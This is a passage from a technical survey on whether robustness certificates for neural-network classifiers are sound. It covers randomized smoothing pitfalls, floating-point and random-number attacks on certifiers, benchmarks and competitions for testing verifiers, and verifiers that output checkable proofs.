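Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem by finding the worst-case base classifier, the one whose winning probability p drops most when the attacker adds a perturbation δ. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Moving the input by δ lowers the winner's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. The theorem holds for any network because no other base classifier with the same p has a larger drop.

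Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it. It runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input and selects the most frequent class. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for the selected class and computes a lower confidence bound on p. This bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α, usually 0.1%. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the certifier abstains.

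For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1%, the calculation gives:

| Votes for the selected class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius | Radius if the raw share replaced the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.906 | unlimited |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 | 1.163 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 1.163 |
| 50,300 of 100,000 | 0.498 | abstains | 0.004 |

With 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 3.81σ.

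### The same noise at every point of the ball

A large σ allows large radii but blurs the image, so inputs near a decision boundary do better with a small σ. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, therefore choose σ separately for each input, using gradient ascent to maximize R. But the proof assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ, so each radius is correct for a classifier that uses that σ everywhere. The deployed classifier uses a different σ at a neighbouring input, where the vote may return a different class.

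*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) gives a counterexample in the plane. The base classifier returns class 1 inside the unit circle and class 0 outside it. At the point (50, 0), the reported radius keeps growing as σ grows. With σ = 20, only about one noisy copy in 18,000 lands inside the circle, and the formula gives a radius of 77. The ball of that radius around (50, 0) includes the origin. At the origin, however, the optimisation starts from σ = 0.25 and reduces it, so almost every noisy copy stays inside the circle and the majority vote is class 1.

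In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ can change the vote. The noise added to the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image has an almost constant length, about 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and 24.9 for σ = 0.45, which typically varies by only about 0.3. Suppose the base classifier returns class 1 for points more than 26.3 away from x and class 2 for all others. With σ = 0.5 at x, the classifier assigns nearly every noisy copy to class 1, and the certifier reports a radius of about 1.8. With σ = 0.45 at a neighbouring input, the classifier assigns nearly every copy to class 2, however close the neighbour is to x.

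Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far σ can fall before certification becomes impossible. If the ratio of a neighbour's σ to the σ at x is below the value in the table, no certificate can cover that neighbour, however close it is to x.

| Dataset | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

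Certifying a useful distance requires the two values of σ to be even closer. Súkeník and colleagues therefore reject the original results of Alfarra and colleagues, of Insta-RS, and of *ANCER*, which also adapts the shape of the noise to each input. They argue that nothing in these methods keeps σ from changing too quickly, but they do not show a counterexample for a trained image classifier.

In a later version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues explain the problem and fix it by adding a memory that stores every certified input with its class and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball with a different class, the system returns the stored class and shrinks the new ball to fit inside the stored one. If the new ball only overlaps a stored ball with a different class, the system shrinks the new ball until the two no longer overlap. *ANCER* uses the same kind of memory,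 but for its reported results it abstains whenever two certified regions overlap.

The memory prevents contradictions between stored certificates, but it makes the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and two devices with different memories can disagree. Súkeník and colleagues also point out that the memory makes the smoothing formula irrelevant. A system with such a memory could give every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5, because the 10,000 images are so far apart that the balls would probably not overlap. Alfarra and colleagues never found an overlap between differently classified inputs in their experiments, but this may be due more to the distance between test images than to the validity of the radii.

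Varying σ is valid if it changes slowly enough. Súkeník and colleagues limit the change over a distance d to a factor of e^(rd), where r is a small constant such as 0.01. For each candidate radius, their certifier checks the smallest and largest σ that a neighbour at that distance could have. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this method certified more than a constant σ of 0.12 or 0.25 but generally less than a constant σ of 0.5. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports no notable improvement over ordinary smoothing.

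### Denoisers and discarded votes

Ordinary classifiers perform badly on noisy images, so many recent systems first denoise each copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise, denoising the copy and classifying the result. The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier, including a denoiser and a classifier combined. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) confirms that the certificate remains valid. A poor denoiser lowers p and therefore the radius, but it cannot make the certificate unsound.

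The theorem requires that the base classifier receive only the noisy copy. If the classifier also had the original image, it could ignore the noise, and its votes would be unanimous even if it were as fragile as an ordinary network. This matters for denoisers that use the input repeatedly, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which is guided over several steps. That method needs a different proof, based on differential privacy, which limits how much all the steps together can reveal about the input. Once the method reaches this limit, the remaining steps have to run without guidance.

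The formula can also fail if the certifier discards some of the votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audited AuditVotes, which counts only the noisy copies it decides to retain. The theorem for AuditVotes's extension to images applies the Gaussian formula to the class's share of the retained copies, but the proof is about the probability that a copy is both retained and assigned to the class.

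The difference can be large. Suppose the method retains 10% of the copies, and 99% of those vote for the winner. The theorem's formula gives a radius of 2.33σ. But the winner's retained votes make up only 9.9% of all copies, and the other classes' retained votes 0.1%. In the worst case, a perturbation of length

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(0.099) − Φ⁻¹(0.001)) ≈ 0.90σ

makes the two equal, so the reported radius would be 2.6 times too large. The audit does not extend to AuditVotes' separate certificate for graphs.

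### What a failure probability of 0.1% covers

A smoothing certifier is unsound if, for some input, it issues a false certificate with probability above the stated α. A single false certificate does not by itself show this, because the method allows false certificates with probability up to α.

The usual α of 0.1% applies to each input separately, and the probability is over the random noise samples. Among 10,000 certificates, up to ten confidence bounds can therefore be expected to exceed the true p. Not all of the affected certificates would be false, because most networks are more robust than the worst case in the proof. In an ImageNet experiment, Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples for only 17% of the inputs when they searched up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% at twice the radius.

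Someone who wants all 10,000 certificates to be true together with a probability of 99.9% can set α to one in ten million for each. For a unanimous vote, this stricter α lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, and using 2.3 times as many noisy copies restores it. That increase seems moderate, although Hu and colleagues argue that lowering the error rate takes far more copies. They also argue that even error rates below 0.1% make smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and this point stands because no number of copies brings the failure probability to zero.

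Some new methods replace the guarantee for each input with an average over inputs. Certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and uses conformal prediction to calibrate the predictions once on held-out data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that need less computation and have average ("marginal") guarantees. Conformal guarantees normally assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A method with an average failure rate of 0.1% could still fail on every image of a rare type, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can target that type.

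Statistical mistakes can raise the failure probability above α. If the certifier selects the class and bounds its probability from the same sample, a tie between two classes gives it two chances to be wrong, which doubles the failure probability to 0.2%. Certifying the same input 20 times and keeping the largest radius can raise it to about 2%. Using the raw share of votes instead of the lower bound is much worse, because it overestimates the class's probability about half the time. Súkeník and colleagues suspect from the paper's description that Insta-RS made this mistake, but they had no code to check.

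The votes must also be independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, by Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein, gives the example of a base classifier that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 from then on. A certifier would confidently certify class 0 for the first few inputs, even though later votes on the same inputs would go to class 1. Reusing one set of noise for many images is much less harmful, because each certificate keeps its failure probability, although several may now fail together.

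A convincing counterexample needs its own confidence bound, just as a certificate does. Jin and colleagues reported that their rounding attack also worked on smoothed classifiers, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. Jin and colleagues apparently accepted a simple majority of noisy copies as proof that the class had changed. Near the decision boundary, a sampled majority is often wrong by chance, and an attack that tries many candidates will eventually find such a case.

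### Gaussian noise in floating-point arithmetic

The theorem assumes noise that can take any real value. Floating-point arithmetic rounds the sum of an input and its noise, and the rounding can reveal which input the noise was added to. Voráček and Hein use this to construct false certificates.

On a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits, adding noise to a grey pixel of value 0.824 always gives a multiple of 0.001. Adding noise to a black pixel of value 0 can give other numbers, such as 0.0123. Suppose the base classifier subtracts 0.824 from the noisy pixel, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the noisy pixel and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it would return class 1 for every input. With rounding, it still returns class 1 for noisy copies of the grey pixel, but it returns class 0 for 0.0123, because the subtraction gives −0.8117, which the computer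 rounds to −0.812, and adding 0.824 then gives 0.012.

Voráček and Hein ran this test with σ = 0.5 and a pixel value of 210/255, or about 0.82. All 100,000 noisy copies were classified as class 1, and the certifier reported a radius of 1.26. Their program used a simpler confidence bound than usual; the usual one would have given 1.9. At a pixel value of 0, only 46% of the noisy copies were classified as class 1, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at a distance of about 0.8, well inside the certified radius. This error is far larger than the rounding error in a computed radius, which typically affects only the last digits.

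The trick becomes more powerful when the classifier tests more pixels. A base classifier can apply the test to all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image and return class 1 only if every one passes. Brightening 512 random coordinates by 1/255 each, a change of length less than 0.09, then lowers the share of votes for class 1 from almost 100% to at most 20%.

Voráček and Hein extended this to a whole benchmark by storing test images in the classifier. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and built a classifier that nominally received correct certificates of radius 3 for all 1,000 test images they used. However, each of these images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier needs only linear layers and ReLUs. A dishonest company that knew the test set could use this classifier for the test images and an ordinary network for all others, so the product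 would behave normally outside the test.

Rounding each noisy image to coarser steps before classification removes most of this information. Some remains because a rounding error can still push a value across a nearby border between two steps. The software that generates the Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors, which nobody has bounded.

Voráček and Hein sample noisy pixel values directly instead of adding noise to the image. They place a rounding step before the base classifier, so that each noisy pixel can take only a limited number of values, spaced 1/255 apart. They compute the probability of each value under exact Gaussian noise by evaluating an integral to high precision. The program then draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding pixel value in a table. The original theorem applies to the combination of rounding step and base classifier, because the sampled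 values have the same distribution as if the computer had added exact Gaussian noise and then rounded.

The 64-bit integers make the probabilities in the table very slightly inexact. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image, the probability that this affects any pixel is below 0.0004%. In the example with the grey pixel, the sound procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, so the counterexample lies outside the certified region.

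The procedure adds very little running time if the certifier reuses the noise for all images. Certification then took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard method. Drawing new noise for each image raised this to 31.7 seconds. If inputs are not already multiples of a fixed step, the certifier can round them first and reduce the radius by the distance they moved. With steps of 1/1000 on CIFAR-10, the reduction is at most 0.028, half the figure printed in the paper.

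For standard networks, the sound and unsound procedures gave nearly the same results. The table shows the share of 500 CIFAR-10 test images that one network classified correctly and that the procedure certified as robust.

| σ and radius | Standard procedure | Sound procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, radius 0.5 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 0.5, radius 1 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 1, radius 2 | 11.0% | 11.2% |

On the CIFAR-10 networks that Voráček and Hein tested, the standard and sound procedures never differed by more than one percentage point, and the sound procedure was sometimes ahead. Published smoothing results for ordinary image classifiers are therefore probably close to what a sound procedure would give. They caution that the lack of a counterexample does not prove the standard certificates correct. The sound version adds so little computation that there is little reason not to use it for images.

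### Attacks through the random-number generator

If the noise is weaker than the certifier assumes, the noisy copies stay too close to the input and the network gives them the same label too often. For a linear classifier, noise at half the intended strength doubles the reported radius. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) studies an attacker who controls the random numbers, for instance through a compromised software library or cloud service, but leaves the network, the input and the certifier's code unchanged.

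Researchers first replaced the Gaussian noise with other distributions, which inflated many certified radii but in some cases also reduced accuracy enough for a user to notice. They then made small changes inside a widely used random-number generator, which made the noise lopsided or gave it the wrong spread. They tested both approaches on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image.

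The strongest change to the generator inflated one radius by a factor of 81. That image's original radius must have been below 0.01, because the largest possible radius with these settings is 0.80. A more informative result is that 28% of the images whose predicted class stayed the same received a radius more than 1.5 times the original. Dahiya and colleagues compared radii but did not search for counterexamples, so they did not establish how many of the inflated certificates were false.

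A standard test for Gaussian noise immediately detected the strongest attack. The subtlest version passed that test, but it inflated no radius by more than about six times, and only 7% of radii by more than 1.5 times.

The US standards institute NIST publishes tests for random-number generators. Three of them reliably detected even the subtle attacks in sequences of a million bits, but detection became likely only above 100,000 bits, far more than the 100 that NIST recommends as a minimum for these tests. The tests also examine the generator's raw bits, whereas smoothing depends on the Gaussian numbers computed from them. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the Gaussian numbers directly, with several different tests and about 100,000 samples. Testing continuously would be too slow, because the NIST tests alone take hours. Voráček and Hein's procedure does not prevent these attacks either,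 because it assumes that the coin is fair.

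## Finding unsound certifiers by testing

Testing can show that a certifier is unsound, but not that it is sound. A certificate covers every input within the certified radius, so a single one that the network assigns to another class refutes it. If an attack finds no such input, the certificate may be true or the attack may have been too weak.

### Checking a refutation

Attack software usually measures the distance between the certified input x and the altered input x′ in floating-point arithmetic, which can make a point just outside the ball appear to be inside. Floating-point numbers are fractions, so a program can easily avoid this error by adding up the squared differences without rounding and comparing the sum with ε², which also avoids a square root. For 8-bit images, the check needs little more than whole-number arithmetic. At an ℓ2 distance of ε = 0.3, with pixel values between 0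 and 1, the squared differences between the 8-bit values may add up to at most (0.3 × 255)² = 5,852.25. The check must also use the exact radius. Single precision stores 0.3 as about 0.300000012, so a check that uses the stored value could wrongly count a point at distance 0.30000001 as refuting a certificate for 0.3.

The class of x′ depends on how the network runs, so the examiner has to know which execution the certificate covers. If it covers the network in exact arithmetic, the examiner can compute the scores with fractions, because a ReLU network needs only additions, multiplications and comparisons. If it covers a deployed network, the examiner has to reproduce its number format and order of operations. Murray ran the networks in single precision, rounding every operation separately and allowing gradual underflow. The resulting counterexamples show that the certificates fail for this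 execution, but they don't contradict the theorem that Tobler and colleagues proved about exact arithmetic.

The final check should also be separate from the search. A search program may standardise the inputs, keep its own copy of the network and convert its results to another format. A bug in any of these steps can produce a false counterexample. Murray, who developed parts of the search with generative AI, rechecked every pair independently. In the 2026 verification competition, Agate received no credit for any counterexample, at least partly because of the bug in the code that processed them after the search.

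### Why ordinary benchmarks miss false certificates

Most benchmarks for verifiers consist of trained networks and test inputs, and nobody knows in advance which of the properties to be verified are true. If a verifier wrongly declares an input robust and nobody has a counterexample, the verdict looks like a correct proof, and even like progress if no other verifier reached an answer. For this reason, Marabou's unsound results on vision transformers in 2023 looked like a perfect score.

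Inputs with known counterexamples are a limited test of soundness, because many verifiers run a quick attack first and run the proof code, which might be unsound, only if the attack fails. Ladner and colleagues' results for 2026 suggest that a quick attack is often enough. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines a standard attack with bound propagation, found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN.

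For harder inputs, the right answer is often unknown. In a benchmark of networks trained to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances but left 22 of 60 undecided. A faulty verifier that declared all 22 robust would have gained 220 points unless another tool produced a counterexample.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

To build SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues train small networks to misclassify one chosen point in the ball but resist attacks everywhere else. A quick attack fails, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any certificate it issues is false.

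Each input is a random vector with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates and is randomly assigned to one of two classes. For half of the inputs, Zhou and colleagues choose a point near a corner of the ℓ∞ ball by changing every coordinate by 98% to 100% of ε. They train the network to choose the wrong class at this point, but only by a margin of about 0.01, because a larger margin makes the point easier to find. They also train the network to resist attacks by running an attack in every epoch that searches each ball for misclassified inputs, then correcting the network there.

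These goals conflict, and correcting the network at one point often broke it at points from earlier epochs. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the attack points from the last 300 epochs together. They compared this with ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the latest attack points, on one convolutional network design with two values of ε and two input sizes. Ordinary training produced no hidden counterexamples. When training used the last 300 epochs of attack points, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the 10 planted points per network stayed hidden.

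After training, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted point that these attacks found. Of 260 planted points in 26 networks, 206 remained. They also added 260 inputs without planted points, so that developers cannot assume every certificate is false. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the hidden points were on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 from the decision boundary, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

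Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of one, with a limit of 100 seconds per input. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT issued false certificates for two networks with average pooling because both used the auto_LiRPA library, which had the stride fault. The 2023 version of Marabou issued false certificates for 29 of 30 inputs with hidden counterexamples, across a tanh network and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how Marabou works with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the exact cause is unknown.

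PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates. For some networks this is little evidence that the tools are sound, because a verifier that returns no verdict cannot issue a false certificate. Neither tool could process the vision transformers, and neither certified any of the ordinary inputs on the average-pooling networks.

Zhou and colleagues also inserted faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a fault must be before the benchmark reveals it. They shrank the input region and every intermediate range towards the values at the unperturbed input. If a neuron has the value 1 there and a range from −1 to 5, shrinking by 25% gives a range from −0.5 to 4. On four convolutional networks, the first false certificate appeared only when they shrank the ranges by 26% to 50%. In another test, they made the verifiers skip a random share of the cases in branch and bound,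 and false certificates appeared only when this share reached 38% to 45%.

The benchmark is therefore good at exposing large errors, such as a layer that the verifier models incorrectly. But on these four networks, it would have missed a verifier whose ranges were all a fifth too narrow, probably because the correct bounds are so loose that even a faulty verifier cannot complete a proof in time. It would almost certainly also miss rounding errors, which are usually many orders of magnitude smaller.

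### Tests with answers known by construction

Test designers can also build networks for which they know the right answer in advance. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns logical formulas into networks. Each input coordinate represents a variable that should be 0 (false) or 1 (true). One output reaches 1 only if the formula is satisfied, and a second output exposes inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Half of the 100 formulas can be satisfied. The competition could therefore check every verdict on this benchmark without any counterexample from the tools, but Ladner and colleagues still list the use of known answers as a future improvement.

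A correct verdict does not prove that the reasoning behind it was correct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, which also compares verdicts with known answers, warns that some correct verdicts could be "lucky guesses". The paper considers having other software verifiers check each tool's reasoning, but rejects the idea because those verifiers could also be wrong.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach to SoundnessBench and construct networks that are certain to be robust. One construction uses pairs of neurons that receive the same sum s but have different biases, for example ReLU(s + 0.5) and ReLU(s). The first is never smaller than the second, so a margin equal to their difference plus a positive constant is always positive. But if s ranges from −1 to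 1, a verifier that treats the neurons separately computes a range of −1 to 1.5 for their difference, while the true range is 0 to 0.5.

These tests reveal how well a verifier proves difficult true properties and whether it reports counterexamples that do not exist. They cannot reveal a false certificate, because every certificate for these networks is true. Troxell and colleagues found several numerical-tolerance problems and one implementation bug in popular verifiers. Most of their constructions rely on short mathematical proofs, but one uses mixed-integer programming to calculate the exact robust radius, so its answers also depend on the solver's arithmetic.

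### How the competition handles disagreement

If one tool in the verification competition reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the second tool has to supply a counterexample. The organisers recompute the network's outputs from the counterexample's input and ignore the outputs the tool submitted. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores 0.

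The penalty discourages guessing only when someone is likely to find a counterexample. If p is the probability that another tool refutes a guess of "robust", the guess earns 10 − 160p points on average, which is positive for any p below 1/16. A wrong answer also cannot take away more than a tool's score for one benchmark, because a negative benchmark total counts as 0. SobolBox, which draws its conclusions from samples, gave 19 correct answers on an image-generation benchmark in 2026 but scored 0 there because of two wrong ones.

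Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, a problem the organisers had not noticed before. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one without tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within 10⁻⁶ of violating the property. In 2026, only counterexamples valid without tolerance counted against other tools' proofs.

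The table shows the number of incorrect results in the main track, including missing or invalid counterexamples. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
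| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| Vibecheck, n2v, Bright | – | – | 0 |

In 2025, the tolerance raised the total from 62 to 495. The number of proofs credited to the tools fell by the same amount, 433, while the number of credited counterexamples did not change. Some of these proofs may have been correct, since a counterexample that needs a tolerance does not refute a proof.

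The two years are hard to compare because the benchmarks and rules changed. NeuralSAT's error count rose from 5 to 94, although both competition reports list the same version of its code. If that entry is correct, the tool did not get worse. Agate's 955 errors include invalid counterexamples, so the total is weak evidence about whether its proofs are sound.

A low error count is not good evidence of soundness either. SobolBox's proofs are unsound because they rely only on samples, yet in 2026 the organisers credited it with 204 proofs and counted only two errors. If thousands of samples reveal no violation, the property is often true, and if it is false, the other tools may not find a counterexample either.

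### Comparing verifiers and shrinking the failing case

Developers can run the same comparison themselves, a method known as differential testing. When two verifiers disagree, one of them must have reported a counterexample, and running the network on it shows which verifier is wrong. Finding the bug can still be hard if the network has thousands of neurons.

*DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates the next step with delta debugging, which repeatedly simplifies a failing case and keeps each change only if the failure persists. The program starts with a faulty verifier, a second verifier that gives the right answer, and a network on which the two disagree. It then shrinks the network while trying to preserve the network's behaviour at the counterexample.

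The most effective simplification removes ReLUs. Suppose that, at the counterexample, three neurons receive the values 4, 2 and −2. The first two ReLUs pass their values on unchanged and the third returns 0, so DelBugV replaces the first two with the linear function y = x and the third with y = 0. It can then merge the layer with the next one. DelBugV also converts convolutions into ordinary layers and merges pairs of neurons. After each change, it runs both verifiers again, and if they no longer disagree, it undoes the change and tries another.

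Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, involving four verifiers. Eleven of the networks had 310 neurons, which DelBugV reduced to between 6 and 13. It reduced the largest network from 9,326 neurons to 12. Elsaleh and Katz report an average reduction of 96.8%, though the average calculated from the sizes they list is 97.6%. They did not measure whether the smaller networks helped developers find the bugs faster.

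The correct verdict for the simplified network may differ from the correct verdict for the original. The faulty verifier could even be right about the simplified network and the other verifier wrong. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely because each change is small, and they suggest using several reference verifiers that must all agree. Running the final network on the final counterexample would also reveal such a reversal.

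Differential testing cannot detect an error that all the verifiers share. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly certified inputs for the same two average-pooling networks in SoundnessBench because both used the auto_LiRPA library. A developer who compared only these two verifiers might have taken their agreement as confirmation that the certificates were correct. SuperSimple also builds on auto_LiRPA, so agreement among all three would still be weak evidence that the library's bounds are correct.

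### Checking intermediate results and auditing code

A verifier can compute wrong bounds and still reach the right verdict, so comparing verdicts can miss faults. A more sensitive test is to run the network on sample inputs from the ball and check that every neuron's value lies within its computed range. In the earlier example, the certifier that left out the intercept computed a lower bound of 1.83 for the margin 2.5 − a − b. Its certificate happened to be true, but running the network once, on the unperturbed input, would have exposed the fault, because the margin there is only 1.5.

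ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes a check of this kind. It still had ten incorrect results in the 2026 competition, though some or all may have been invalid counterexamples. The check can miss a wrong range if none of the sampled inputs fall outside it. The check also cannot detect a solver that computes correct ranges but wrongly reports that no counterexample exists.

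Reading the code can reveal faults that tests rarely trigger. Tobler and colleagues, for example, found the faults in Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's certifier while developing a verified replacement. Auditors can also look for known patterns, such as a small constant that prevents division by zero, which caused errors in both that certifier and auto_LiRPA. AI systems seem well suited to this work, but their published audits of certifiers are hard to find. A fault they suspect would need the same confirmation as any other, ideally a counterexample that passes an exact check.

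Most documented uses of AI are in writing such software. Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, took second place in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,947 of them with proofs, and had no incorrect results. Several older tools have worse records, but the competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

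## Certificates that can be checked independently

Proving a verifier correct could rule out bugs that testing misses, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the direct verification of a mature verifier "close to infeasible". α,β-CROWN builds on seven earlier methods and libraries, according to Ladner and colleagues. The alternative is to leave the verifier unverified and have it output a proof of each answer, which a much smaller program, the proof checker, can confirm. A bug in the verifier may then produce a faulty proof, but a correct checker will reject it.

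Running the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, so only the answer that none exists needs such a proof.

### Adding up inequalities

The proof can be a list of multipliers for the constraints. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution. The multipliers for inequalities must not be negative, while those for equations can have either sign. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

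The network with two hidden neurons from the section on output bounds can serve as an example. Its neurons are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − x), its margin is 2.5 − a − b, and x ranges from −1 to 2. A counterexample would need a + b − 2.5 ≥ 0. CROWN's upper lines for the two neurons, multiplied by 3 to remove the fractions, are 2x + 2 − 3a ≥ 0 and 4 − 2x − 3b ≥ 0. With the multipliers 3, 1 and 1, the sum is

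3(a + b − 2.5) + (2x + 2 − 3a) + (4 − 2x − 3b) = −1.5.

At a counterexample, all three terms on the left would be nonnegative, so they could not add up to −1.5. The three multipliers therefore prove that no counterexample exists, provided the two lines are valid.

In larger networks, the lines are often too loose to give a contradiction. The verifier can then split a ReLU into two linear cases, one where the neuron is inactive (x ≤ 0 and a = 0) and one where it is active (x ≥ 0 and a = x). Splitting both neurons in the example gives four cases, and each has its own contradiction that doesn't depend on CROWN's lines.

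| Neuron a | Neuron b | Terms that cannot be negative at a counterexample | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | (−x) + (x − 1) | −1 |
| inactive | active | (a + b − 2.5) + (−a) + (1 − x − b) + (x + 1) | −0.5 |
| active | inactive | (a + b − 2.5) + (x − a) + (−b) + (2 − x) | −0.5 |
| active | active | (a + b − 2.5) + (x − a) + (1 − x − b) | −1.5 |

The cases form a proof tree. Its root is the original question, each branching point splits on a ReLU, and each leaf holds the multipliers for one case. The checker confirms that the root matches the network and the property, that every split covers both cases of its ReLU, and that the multipliers at every leaf prove a contradiction.

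Splitting n neurons can produce a proof tree with up to 2ⁿ leaves. Verifiers avoid most of these splits in practice, but no known method keeps the proofs short for every network. If proof size always grew only polynomially, NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open question in complexity theory.

### Proofs from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this kind of proof to the verifier Marabou. Marabou solves the linear part of each case with the simplex algorithm, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. The extended version records the multipliers as it runs, so it already has them when it reaches a contradiction.

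Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables many thousands of times during a run. Storing a proof of every intermediate bound would take too much memory, and most of these bounds may play no part in the final contradiction, so Marabou stores only two lists of multipliers per variable, one each for the current lower and upper bounds. Some bounds follow from the shape of the ReLU rather than from a linear equation. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. The proof records such steps as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows from a fixed list of rules.

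Isac and colleagues tested the program on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing aircraft collisions. Marabou reported that no counterexample existed for 113 of 180 queries. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the queries. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query.

The checker accepted 97 of the 113 proofs (86%) in full. In the other 16, it rejected 77 leaves. Isac and colleagues passed these 77 cases to cvc5, an SMT solver, which proved each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right even where its proofs had faults, which probably came from rounding. The result also suggests that a fast verifier could produce most of each proof, with a slower, more precise solver repairing the few leaves that fail.

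The true overhead may be higher than 5.7%. Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening components that could not yet produce proofs, so the figure probably leaves out the time those components would have saved. Marabou also simplified each query before it started recording the proof, so the proofs do not cover this step.

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that proof production worked with only some of the verifier's features. Proof production supports piecewise-linear activation functions such as the ReLU, so it could not have exposed Marabou's false certificates in SoundnessBench, which were for a tanh network and two vision transformers.

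### A checker with its own proof

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Its own calculations can therefore be wrong. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker calculates with exact numbers.

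Desmartin and colleagues proved the part of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on, namely that a system has no solution if suitable multipliers give a contradiction. They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU cover every input and that all eight of Marabou's rules for ReLU lemmas are valid. Imandra found the proofs for the eight rules automatically. No proof yet combines these results and covers the entire program.

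Desmartin and colleagues tested both checkers on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot. Both accepted all 90, but the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. They attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make proofs easier, so a faster version seems possible. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the C++ checker, though one benchmark is weak evidence about harder problems.

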